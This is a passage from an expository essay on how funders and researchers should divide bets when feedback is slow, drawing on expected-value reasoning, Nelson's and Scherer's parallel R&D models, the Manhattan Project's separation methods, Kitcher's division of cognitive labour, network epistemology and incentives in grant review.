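Karnofsky accepts that a funder should be neutral about risk, since failing to do good has no penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy, and he sees a case for backing the best guess. He argues for spreading money because of diminishing returns. He guesses that, past a certain point, ten times as much money for one cause does only twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten units of money to divide among ten worldviews. One unit of money does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 under each of the others. Spending everything on the best does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while spreading the money evenly does 5 + 9 = 14.

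With these numbers, spreading does better as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the rest. If it were a hundred times as good, concentrating would yield 200 and spreading 109. Karnofsky accepts this limit and says his argument holds only for worldviews of roughly similar expected value.

Karnofsky also has an argument that doesn't require comparing good across worldviews. If people with different values made an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich, they might decide that whoever ended up with far more money than the others must put some of it into the causes the others cared about most. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person's own cause would lose at most half of what it might have had, and the others would gain a great deal. By 2018, according to a summary of *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018), he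 was proposing to divide capital into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each bucket would depend on how credible the worldview seems, how much is at stake and what such a fairness agreement would require.

A third benefit, in Karnofsky's view, is that a funder who builds expertise in several causes can quickly move money if its best guess changes. This benefit is weaker when results are missing, but it remains because new arguments can still change people's minds about values.

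Spreading bets suits a large funder better than a researcher. Karnofsky was considering budgets of tens of millions of dollars a year for each cause, whereas one person's work over forty years seldom brings a cause near the point where ten times the effort only doubles the good. A researcher torn between worldviews can choose one if other people are pursuing the rest.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

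Expected value can also favour bets that are almost certain to fail. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor who could spend $1,000 on reducing the risk of human extinction, with perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion that the gift prevents it. If the future is valuable enough, that gift has a higher expected value than a gift to a global health charity.

Doubts about judging a bet by its expected payoff are old. In the St Petersburg paradox, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, yet Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20 to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that each further dollar is worth less than the one before. That solves this version, but the paradox returns if the prizes grow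 fast enough.

A researcher could instead ignore any chance below some threshold. According to Greaves and colleagues, this leads to much the same trouble as being risk-averse about one's own contribution, because the chance that any one person makes the difference can be tiny even when the group's chance is large. Suppose a million researchers each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of them solves it, but if each ignores her own chance, nobody tries.

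Another reason for doubt is that the numbers in such a calculation are often guesses. Some people argue that work on the far future is the best choice even if the case for it has a 99% chance of being mistaken, because so much is at stake if it is right. Karnofsky objects that people who reason this way leave themselves almost no realistic chance of changing their minds. He doubts that anyone can estimate expected value well enough to support such a conclusion, and he treats the worldviews he finds plausible as roughly comparable. A researcher who overestimates the value of a result a thousandfold may never discover the error if the result never arrives.

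## Bets in parallel or one after another

A funder who plans to back several approaches to one problem also has to decide when to start each one. The funder can pursue several at once, which is called parallel search, or start the next only after judging the last, which is called sequential search.

Suppose there are five independent approaches, each with a 30% chance of working, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one works is 83% whether they are tried in parallel or in sequence. A parallel search runs all five trials and finishes in one round. A sequential search stops at the first success, so it takes 2.8 trials and 2.8 rounds on average. Searching in sequence therefore saves an average of 2.2 trials however long a round lasts, but the delay grows with the length of the round. The average delay is 1.8 years if a round lasts one year and nearly 18 years if a round lasts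 ten, in which case the fifth approach might not begin until year 40.

Running trials one after another has a second advantage when the searcher can learn from a failure how to choose or improve the next trial. This isn't possible if all five start on the same day.

### Nelson's aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson published the best-known example in 1961, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks it. The US Air Force wants a new fighter and can't tell in advance which design is good. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 0.4 probability of showing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 0.6 probability of showing a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months.

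With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. With two built side by side, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the air force has a 64% chance of having a good design to develop. The expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months.

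A second prototype costs $10 million and saves an average of $12 million, because it raises the chance of a good design by 24 percentage points and a good design is $50 million cheaper to finish. A third also costs $10 million but adds only 14.4 points, for an average saving of $7.2 million.

Nelson compared only plans that build all the prototypes at the same time. Scherer adds a sequence in which the air force shelves a poor design and builds another, up to three in all. On average, the air force builds 1.96 prototypes, for $19.6 million. It finishes a good design 78.4% of the time, which adds $39.2 million to the expected cost, and otherwise has to develop a poor one, which adds $21.6 million. The total is $80.4 million, the cheapest so far, but the expected time is 65.7 months.

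| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| Two in parallel | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three in parallel | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Up to three in sequence | 80.4 | 65.7 |
| Two in parallel, then two more if both are poor | 83.7 | 51.1 |

The choice depends on what saving a month is worth. Two prototypes in parallel cost $7.6 million more than the three-stage sequence and save 14.9 months, so they are worth it if a month is worth more than about $510,000. Nelson valued a month at $1 million, which made three in parallel the best of his plans. On the same assumptions, the mixed plan in the last row does better still. It takes about nine days longer than two in parallel but costs $4.3 million less, because the air force pays for the second pair only when it needs them.

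If the prototype stage took ten years instead of 20 months and cost the same, the sequence would take 111 months longer than two prototypes in parallel. The parallel plan would then be worth its extra cost if each month saved were worth more than about $69,000.

Scherer objects to assigning a fixed price to each month of delay. A late project loses the benefits it would have produced during the delay, so a month saved is worth whatever the finished aircraft would have been worth in that month. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted at a meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. In Nelson's example, this holds for going from one prototype to two, but not for adding more.

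### How many trials, in how many rounds

Scherer also studied problems with much longer odds, such as the search for a drug molecule that works in animals. In his model each trial costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1% chance of success. A success brings $25,000 a year until year 25, and the discount rate is 6%. He calculated the most profitable number of trials for plans that spread them over one to four rounds and stop at the first success.

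| Rounds | Trials planned | Trials run on average | Chance of success | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 123 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 222 | 126 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 127 | 93% | 1.92 |

Going from one round of trials to four more than doubles the number planned but raises the number run by less than a fifth, because an early success cancels the rest. Two rounds are much more profitable than one, but a third or fourth adds little. In batched bandits, a single chance to correct course also removes most of the loss.

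The best number of trials rises with the yearly benefit, and it rises fastest when each trial is unlikely to succeed. A low chance of success is therefore a reason to run more trials, but only up to a point. At a 1% chance, no plan makes a profit if the yearly benefit is much below $10,000, so the best number of trials is zero.

Rounds should vary in size. In a 1966 paper, Scherer calculated that if each trial has a 5% chance of success, the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance in six rounds is to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 trials. The largest rounds come last because the searcher will probably never have to pay for them. He also showed that the approaches with the best odds should go first. The case for running projects in sequence is stronger when later projects can learn from finished ones. The case for running them in parallel is stronger when they can exchange ideas while under way,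 or when a second success has value of its own.

So far every success has been worth the same. Scherer used a dartboard with 100 cells to model the case where a few successes are worth far more than the rest. Each cell holds a payoff drawn from a very skewed distribution. Each throw costs money and lands at random, and a second hit on the same cell earns nothing. Across 40 simulated boards, the best cell's value ranged from $58,010 to more than $1 million.

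At $6,000 a throw, someone with perfect aim would hit the 22 cells worth more than that and stop. Someone throwing at random did best with 50 throws, because finding the valuable cells meant hitting many poor ones too. At $4,000 or less, random throwers did best with at least 100 throws, the most Scherer tried. At $8,000 they did best with 20, about the same number as with perfect aim. Scherer warns that the results for expensive throws are erratic, because one lucky hit can change the average. He also assumes that the throws are independent. In a set of 100, about 36 landed on a cell already hit, and an organisation that favours one technical approach would waste more throws this way.

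### When waiting costs more than testing

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, derive the best mixture of parallel and sequential testing from two costs. In their model, exactly one of N candidate designs is right, and a test shows for certain whether a candidate is the right one. Each test costs c, and each round of waiting for results costs c_τ. The engineer tests the candidates in batches, the most likely ones first, and stops when she finds the right one. The best number of successive batches is the whole-number part of

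1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/c_τ),

but never less than 1 or more than N.

When all the candidates are equally likely, the batch sizes follow from weighing one small change. Suppose the first batch has x₁ candidates and the second x₂, and the engineer moves one candidate from the second to the first. She now always pays for that test, even when another candidate in the first batch turns out to be right, which adds c·x₁/N to the expected cost. In return, there is a 1/N chance that the moved candidate is the right one, in which case she avoids the whole second round and saves c_τ + c·x₂. The two sides balance when

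x₁ = x₂ + c_τ/c.

Each batch should therefore be larger than the next by c_τ/c tests. The table shows the result for 100 equally likely candidates.

| Cost of waiting one round, measured in tests | Batches | Tests run on average | Rounds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 100 batches of one | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 65 | 2 |
| 50 | 75, 25 | 81 | 1.25 |
| 100 or more | All at once | 100 | 1 |

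In the second row the formula gives five batches, but the fifth is empty.

A longer feedback lag raises c_τ and moves the best plan down the table. Cheaper tests also move it down. When new laboratory methods cut the cost of making and testing a chemical compound, drug companies went from testing five or ten at a time to testing hundreds or thousands. Faster tests move the best plan back up. Car makers who can replace a physical prototype with a computer simulation get results almost at once, so they can learn from each test before running the next.

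Many research tests are also unreliable, and the published record is inconsistent on how this affects the best number to run in parallel. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in a draft of the same paper, prove that less reliable tests raise that number, because the engineer needs more rounds to reach a given level of confidence and each round takes time. The abstract of the 2001 version states the opposite. Neither result helps with a test that reveals nothing, since no number of rounds would bring her closer to the answer.

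Splitting a problem into parts can matter more than choosing whether to run bets in parallel or one after another. Loch and colleagues repeat Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who learns only whether the door opens would try about 50 billion billion combinations on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500 trials. Similarly, a slow final result matters less when the parts of a research problem can be checked separately.

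### Five ways to make the material for a bomb

Nelson's 1959 study of parallel development used the American atomic bomb programme as its example. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, a new element made in a nuclear reactor. The main ways to separate out the uranium-235 were to push uranium as a gas through a fine barrier (gaseous diffusion), spin it in a centrifuge, or sort its atoms with magnets (the electromagnetic method).

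In May 1942 the US government was supporting five approaches to building an atomic bomb (some histories count four), each expected to cost about $100 million, according to Scherer. James Conant, the chemist who advised the government on the programme, could back them all, or bet on one and risk having no bomb. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* recounts that Conant feared Germany was up to a year ahead and wrote that "Three months' delay might be fatal." He thought there would be much less need to bet heavily if the bomb were merely useful to the war effort. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes Conant's warning that unforeseen delays could separate the methods by six months or a year, so anyone who dropped some of them might unknowingly keep a slower one. Another reason to back them all, Conant admitted, was that scientists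 whose methods he rejected might take their complaints to the public.

The rankings kept changing. In December 1941, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked best, according to Scherer. By the spring, both had run into engineering trouble, and the electromagnetic method was doing so well that President Roosevelt was told it might be a short cut to the bomb (Atomic Archive, *Continuing Efforts on Isotope Separation*). That autumn the committee in charge considered relying on it alone, until Conant talked them out of it (Atomic Archive, *Isotope Separation Methods*). In mid-November the programme cancelled the centrifuge and ranked gaseous diffusion below both the electromagnetic plant and the first pile (Atomic Archive, *Time for Decisions*). Within weeks a review committee wanted to put gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium to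 matter. Conant disagreed, and the two sides settled on a medium-sized electromagnetic plant (US Department of Energy, *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*).

In 1944 both uranium plants were in serious difficulty. The navy had been separately developing another method, thermal diffusion, which the programme's leaders had passed over at the start. None of the methods enriched uranium well enough alone. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested feeding the other plants with the slightly enriched uranium from thermal diffusion. By spring 1945 the uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant. Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel projects need not choose a single approach, since they can also combine approaches or add new ones during the project.

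The programme does show how poor early rankings can be. Someone who had backed only the two favourites of December 1941 would have been left with one method cancelled within a year and another still struggling in 1944. The centrifuge was a sound method, and Scherer points out that low-income countries later came to prefer it, but it was too slow to develop for a programme in which months of delay mattered. One successful programme, famous because it succeeded, can't show how often parallel search is worth its cost.

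### Where the lesson stops

Lenfle reports that RAND economists found the gain from further parallel trials falls quickly after the third or fourth. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel projects when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. RAND's summary of the study adds that early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) likewise recommends that managers continue several approaches until they can make a clear choice.

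Nelson's prototypes meet that condition, because the air force learns each one's type after 20 months, before it spends most of the money. If the tests revealed nothing, a second prototype would add $10 million to the expected cost and save no time, since the air force would still be choosing blindly. If they revealed the types of both aircraft half the time and nothing otherwise, the second prototype would save an average of $6 million in later costs and 3.6 months. If each month saved is worth $1 million, the total saving is $9.6 million, slightly less than the prototype's cost. Conant's methods also meet the condition, because each laboratory could measure how much uranium it had separated. By November 1942 the gaseous diffusion group had produced none.

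A researcher also can't work full time on two bets at once, and if each needs all her time, dividing it only delays the first result. The air force can pay two teams to build two prototypes in the same 20 months. One engineer who divided her time evenly between them would need 40 months to finish both. If she built them one after the other and stopped at the first good design, she would need 32 months on average.

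Overlapping projects makes more sense when most of the lag is waiting. Suppose each of the five approaches in the opening example needs one year of her work, and the verdict comes nine years later. If she starts one a year, she has all five verdicts by year 14. If she waits for each verdict before starting the next approach, only four fit into a 40-year career, and her chance of at least one success falls from 83% to 76%. Overlapping the projects adds at most four years of work. The student can't overlap projects this way on her slow line, which needs her work every year.

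A funder can support several researchers at once, so it can run slow lines of research in parallel. In Loch and colleagues' model, a very high cost of waiting is a reason to test every candidate at once. But the model assumes that results arrive at the end of the round. Without results, the funder can't drop the failures or combine the parts that worked, so it has to fund every line to the end. In Nelson's example, developing two designs into finished aircraft would cost $180 million on average, about twice as much as building two prototypes and developing the better one. Without a test, the air force still wouldn't know which aircraft to fly.

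## Dividing the bets among many researchers

A funder can assign several teams to different approaches, but most researchers choose their own subjects. If they all see the same evidence and each works on whatever looks best, they will all end up on the same approach. Philosophers and economists have asked how a research community should divide its effort, and whether researchers left to themselves will divide it that way.

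*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with the chemists of the 1780s, who had to choose between an old theory of burning, based on a supposed substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favours the old theory by 51 to 49 until an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, the whole profession would switch theories as soon as the news spread. Kitcher argues that anyone in charge of the chemists would rather have had some of them working on each theory all along.

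Kitcher's historical example is Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to rule it out, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with this minority, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

### How many should work on the weaker approach

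Kitcher then considers N chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They have two methods, and he assumes that at most one of them can succeed. In the simpler version of his model, n people working on a method find the answer within a given period with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. The community does best when one more person would add the same amount to either method. The number on the first method should then be

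n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, and the full chance of success, p, is 50% for the first method and 30% for the second. If k is 0.05, 14 people are enough to give a method half of its full chance.

| Division between the two methods | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 49.7% |
| 55 and 45 (the best division) | 73.6% |
| 66 and 34 | 72.7% |

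The formula first assigns ln(p₁/p₂)/k people, here about ten, to the better method, then splits the rest equally between the two. A community of ten chemists should therefore put everyone on the better method. So should a community of a hundred if both methods respond to effort a tenth as quickly. On a slow problem, a second approach is worth pursuing only if the community is large or has a long time to work.

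Choosing between theories is harder, because the community also has to find out which one is right. Kitcher supposes that one of two theories is true and that the community evaluates them at a "time of reckoning". If everyone has worked on the true theory, the community gains u₁, and if everyone has worked on the false one, it loses u₁. If it has divided its effort, it gains a smaller amount u₂, but only if the true theory has overcome its problems by then and the false one, after a fair trial, has not. Otherwise it gains nothing.

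Dividing researchers is then better if p × u₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂) × u₁, where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems in time. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and u₂ is half of u₁, p has to be above 20%. A long feedback lag pushes p towards zero. Kitcher's model then favours putting everyone on the theory that looks better today, because the comparison that justified dividing them will never be complete. The molecule example avoids this problem because one success is enough and Kitcher assumes that anyone can recognise it.

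### A prize for the first discoverer

Nobody directs the chemists, so Kitcher asks whether selfish motives could divide them. Suppose each wants only to win a prize for finding the structure, and everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to win it. As a method gets more crowded, each person's chance of winning with it falls, so some people will move to the other. The chemists settle at 66 and 34, where each has about a 0.7% chance and nobody gains by switching. They succeed almost as often as under the best division, and far more often than a hundred high-minded chemists who all choose the better method.

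The result depends on the first few people being productive. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, and the first few add very little. If all 100 chemists work on the first method, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. Anyone who switches alone to the second method has a chance of about 0.1%, so nobody switches. If the head of a laboratory can move six people at once, each of the six has a 0.52% chance. Others then improve their own chances by following, until about 62 people are on the first method and 38 on the second, which is enough for both methods to reach their full chance of success. Kitcher concludes that some local autocracy can make a scientific community more flexible.

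The priority rule is science's version of this prize. It gives all or nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way to divide effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes published findings will hold up when others repeat the work. A scientist who repeats the work is not first, so the rule discourages anyone from checking it. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that who benefits from the rule also depends on how news of a discovery spreads, which can put some scientists at a disadvantage.

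The prize also attracts too many people to the same approach, as with the 66 chemists on the better method. Dasgupta and Maskin trace this to the fact that society needs only one good solution, whoever finds it, while each competitor wants to be the one who does. In their model, two research teams each choose a project from a range. Projects closer together in the range are more likely to succeed or fail together, and projects further from the middle cost more.

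Suppose two laboratories each have an even chance of success, and they share a prize of 100 if both succeed. If they use the same approach, they succeed or fail together, so society has a 50% chance of a solution and each laboratory expects 25. If one switches to an unrelated approach, society's chance rises to 75%, a gain of 25 if the solution is worth 100 to society. The laboratory that switches expects 37.5, so it gains only 12.5, and its rival gains the other 12.5. If switching costs 20, the switch would still benefit society, but the laboratory won't make it because it would lose money.

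Dasgupta and Maskin also find that competitors take too much risk. Suppose one laboratory's rival is certain to produce something worth 10, and only the better result earns anything. A safe project worth 9 would earn the laboratory nothing. A gamble with an even chance of 11 or nothing would, on average, earn it 5.5 but improve society's best result by only 0.5. The laboratory would take the gamble even if it cost 3 more than the safe project.

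Slow feedback makes crowding worse. If results came every year, two laboratories that chose the same failing approach could soon change course, but with a lag of 25 years they might duplicate each other for most of a career. Kitcher's model also leaves out the date of the prize. Suppose the second method were just as likely to succeed, but nobody could confirm its success for another 25 years, and each chemist values a prize next year 97% as much as a prize now. The number of chemists willing to work on the second method falls from 34 to 10, and the chance that the community ever finds the structure falls from 73% to 61%. If the prize for the second method came only after the chemists had died, self-interest would lead them all to choose the first.

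### Leaving the trials to others

A prize also gives researchers a reason to do work whose benefits everyone shares. Without one, each may prefer to let the others find out whether a line of research is sound. Keller and colleagues study this problem with several players, each facing the single researcher's choice between a safe arm and a risky one. The risky arms are either all good or all bad, and everyone sees every result, so the whole group learns from a single success that the risky arms are good.

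If N players cooperated, they would keep using the risky arm until their belief that it was good fell to

rs / ((r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs).

This is the same as the lone player's cutoff except for the N. Here r is the discount rate, s is the safe payment, and g is the average yearly payment from a good risky arm. A larger group should keep trying the risky arm even when it is less confident that the arm is good, because more people would benefit from a success.

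Keller and colleagues study players who act separately, in equilibria where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Whenever the players change roles only a finite number of times, the group runs no more trials in total than one player would alone. Whoever runs the last trial can't expect anyone else to continue afterwards, so she stops where a lone player would.

Suppose ten researchers are considering the student's slow line of research. The odds are the same as before, each breakthrough is again worth 200 ordinary results, and the discount rate is 3%. All ten could join the line once it had proved sound.

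| | Belief at which the group stops | Total years of work without success | Share of sound lines the group abandons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers cooperating | 1.4% | 101 | 3% |
| Ten researchers acting separately | 7.7% | 49 | 20% |

The players also take longer to do this smaller amount of work, since some of them wait while others experiment. Keller and colleagues found that players could approach the efficient amount by taking turns infinitely often with smaller and smaller contributions, but they would still experiment too slowly. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2020), Keller and Rady found that players free-ride even when they don't discount the future at all.

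Hörner and colleagues are more optimistic about research in which evidence builds up gradually. In such research, a group can agree that everyone will stop if anyone stops contributing, and this threat can be enough to keep them all working. The threat fails when one breakthrough settles the question, as in the student's search for a single cause, because after a breakthrough everyone wants to work on the line and nobody would carry it out.

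Hiding results can also make people experiment more. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, study two players who take turns and see each other's choices but not each other's results. If one player keeps using the risky arm, the other becomes more hopeful, since the first may have had a success, and continues too. A player without a success therefore has a reason to carry on, to encourage the other to do more trials. If the arm is bad, both eventually give up.

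When results are private, the players do at least as many trials in every equilibrium as they would if results were public. In pure equilibria, where nobody chooses at random, they do between one and two times the socially best number. With the payoffs of the slow line, two researchers who could see each other's results would give up after a combined 48 years of work, while the best total for the pair is 61. If their results were private, they would work a combined 61 to 122 years in a pure equilibrium.

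A researcher on a slow line can't use this kind of persuasion if the lag applies to her as well. In the model of Renault and colleagues, each player learns her own result at once, so her colleagues might infer something about it from her persistence. They can't if she has to wait 25 years like everyone else. The lag also weakens her reason to experiment. In the model of Keller and colleagues, a trial is valuable partly because it helps a player choose better later. If the result comes after she retires, only later researchers can use it, and a selfish researcher will ignore that benefit. She would then stop when her belief fell to 15%, the same cutoff as for a single breakthrough.

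### Hearing less about each other's results

Researchers who share results may all give up on a good idea at the same time. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each studies the treatment they think best. Two therefore test the new one, and both happen to get mildly discouraging results. Each result is one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is worse, and the chance of two such results is 16%. Once the results are shared, all four think the old treatment is probably better, and no one tests the new one.

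If all four researchers hear about both results, the most hopeful one's belief falls from 66% to 46%, and the others' beliefs fall further. They all return to the old treatment. They already understand it well, and working on it teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most hopeful researcher had known only her own result, her belief would have fallen to about 56%, and she would have run another trial of the new treatment, which might have corrected the error.

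Zollman tested the idea in simulations, each repeated 10,000 times. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. The ring reached the truth more often but took much longer. When Zollman compared all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower. A run of unlucky results convinced only part of a sparse network, so someone was usually still testing the better treatment when its results improved.

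Zollman later found that stubbornness has a similar effect. If researchers start with more extreme beliefs, a few bad results won't make them all abandon an approach at once. But this diversity has to end eventually, and a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree, even when the evidence is good. Stubborn researchers may also help others. Using a model in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) found that mavericks spur followers to produce more, and that a mixture of the two does best in many areas of research.

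*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger communities and when each researcher collected more data per round. Communicating less helped only when the researchers had trouble telling the two treatments apart.

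Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies. They note that a field can avoid a premature consensus without anyone ignoring good evidence if its researchers keep exploring both options or if it demands more data before accepting a conclusion. Rosenstock and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble the simulated ones closely enough for the result to apply.

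The best-known historical example of too much communication doing harm is also weak. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people that found no bacteria in the stomach. According to the usual story, it persuaded doctors to stop looking for a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found one in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. They conclude that the case doesn't show this harm, and suspect that other examples will be hard to find.

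Slow research has some of the features that favour a sparse network, especially scarce and ambiguous data, but a sparse network takes too long. In one set of simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, a community of 100 reached the truth 99.12% of the time when everyone shared results, and every time when they formed a ring, with each member sharing only with two neighbours. The fully connected community needed 20 rounds on average and the ring needed 1,977. If a round of trials took a year, the ring would take almost two thousand years longer.

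### Copying what seems to work

In Zollman's simulations, every trial provides unbiased evidence about the treatment. But researchers who never see a final result have to judge one another's work by how well it fits the data they have. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates such communities to test whether scientists should copy the colleagues who seem most successful.

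Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 artificial scientists exploring an invented world with three to eight variables. Some regions of the world had patterns that a theory could capture, and the rest was noise. In each simulation, the scientists carried out 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained on the data that scientist had collected. The scientists also exchanged data and copied parts of one another's theories. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful.

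The scientists judged a theory by how well it fitted the data they had. Louis and Dubova also tested it against the invented world, which the scientists could never do. Theories fitted the world less well than they fitted the data, even when nobody copied anyone. The gap grew as the world became more complex, and it was wider in communities that strongly preferred to copy success.

Copying success made the average theory look better, but its true quality fell very slightly. The worst theories improved and the best ones became much worse. The correlation between the strength of the preference for copying success and true quality was 0.36 for the bottom quarter of theories and −0.57 for the top quarter. Scientists in communities that copied success dropped bad ideas quickly, but their theories became more alike, which left fewer chances to find something better. This loss of variety matters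 most for research with heavy-tailed returns.

In a second experiment, Louis and Dubova searched for the social habits and type of theory that would make the simulated scientists' theories look as successful as possible. The search favored strong copying of success and the most flexible theories, which can fit noise as well as patterns. Compared with communities given random settings, these communities ranked at about the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for true success. A few scientists supplied most of the ideas that others copied, and this inequality was similar to that of citations in real fields. The similarity is weak evidence that real scientists behave like the simulated ones, since Louis and Dubova note that citations can be unequal for many other reasons.

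A simulation of this kind can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect, and it can measure a theory's true quality, which nobody can do for a theory that hasn't had its final test. It can't show how common or how large the effect is in real science. All the scientists in a given simulation followed the same copying rule, each held only one theory, and none could reason about causes or design an instrument. Louis and Dubova say that a mixed population might do better and that the result may not carry over to differently structured worlds.

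### Why reviewers and employers favour safe work

Researchers' choices also depend on who pays them and when. In a 2021 analysis, the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross examined how grant review discourages risk (Musser 2026, *Risky Business*). Because funders judge a project before anyone has done the work, they tend to support projects that are likely to succeed. Bergstrom gives the example of the European Research Council, which boasted that 80% of the projects in its programme for high-risk research had produced major advances. If the projects had been as risky as intended, far more of them should have failed.

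Their 2024 analysis examines how scientists reward one another. Scientists judge their colleagues by what they produce, partly because effort is hard to observe. If a risky project fails, the researcher has little to show for it, and her colleagues can't easily tell whether she was unlucky or idle. Rewarding results encourages people to work hard, but it also encourages them to choose work that is sure to produce something.

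For example, suppose a scientist can choose between a safe project that always produces a result worth 1 and a bold one with a one-in-five chance of a result worth 7.5. The bold project is worth 1.5 on average, so science would do better if she chose it. But if her reward is proportional to her result and her satisfaction grows as the square root of the reward, the safe project gives her a satisfaction of 1 and the bold one an average of 0.2 × √7.5, or about 0.55. She will choose the safe project unless the bold result earns her more than 25 times as much. A fixed salary would remove this bias, but it would also remove the financial reason to work hard.

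Bergstrom suggests that scientists might take more risks if they billed for their hours, as lawyers do, but expects most academics would hate having someone check their hours. He thinks scientists who govern themselves won't choose the reward scheme that makes science most efficient.

The competitors in Dasgupta and Maskin's model take too much risk, while the scientists in Gross and Bergstrom's take too little, because the rewards are different. A scientist whose career depends on publishing steadily has much more to lose by gambling than a laboratory that earns nothing for second place. Both kinds of reward exist in academic life. Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to play it safe, but one recently told him that the job market was now so hard that it made sense to gamble aggressively. Tenure might free people to take risks later, but whether it does depends on how careers actually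 develop.

A long wait for results makes both of Gross and Bergstrom's problems worse. A committee that judged people on the student's slow line after ten years would see no results from more than 90% of them, including most of those on sound lines. Grant reviewers who wrongly turn down slow projects will seldom find out, because nobody does the rejected work and any result would have come too late to count against them.

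Bergstrom proposes funding people instead of projects and judging their work afterwards. This would help with risky work that produces results within a few years. If the result takes 25 years, the funder would have to support someone for most of a career before it had anything to judge.

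## Substitutes for a result that may not come

Funders who can't wait 25 years for a result usually judge the work by a proxy, which is an early, observable measure used in place of the result that matters. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for what pupils will be able to do later, and hiring committees use citations as one for the worth of research. A valid proxy predicts the final result, and still predicts it after people start aiming at the proxy.

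Suppose the supervisor proposes a milestone for the student's slow line, which is to find, within five years, a molecule that changes in the same way in all the diseases she studies. Researchers would reach this milestone on 80% of sound lines and, by coincidence, on 30% of unsound ones. The student began by thinking her line had a 30% chance of being sound. Reaching the milestone should raise this to 53%, and missing it should lower it to 11%. Five years without a breakthrough would, on their own, lower it only to 27%.

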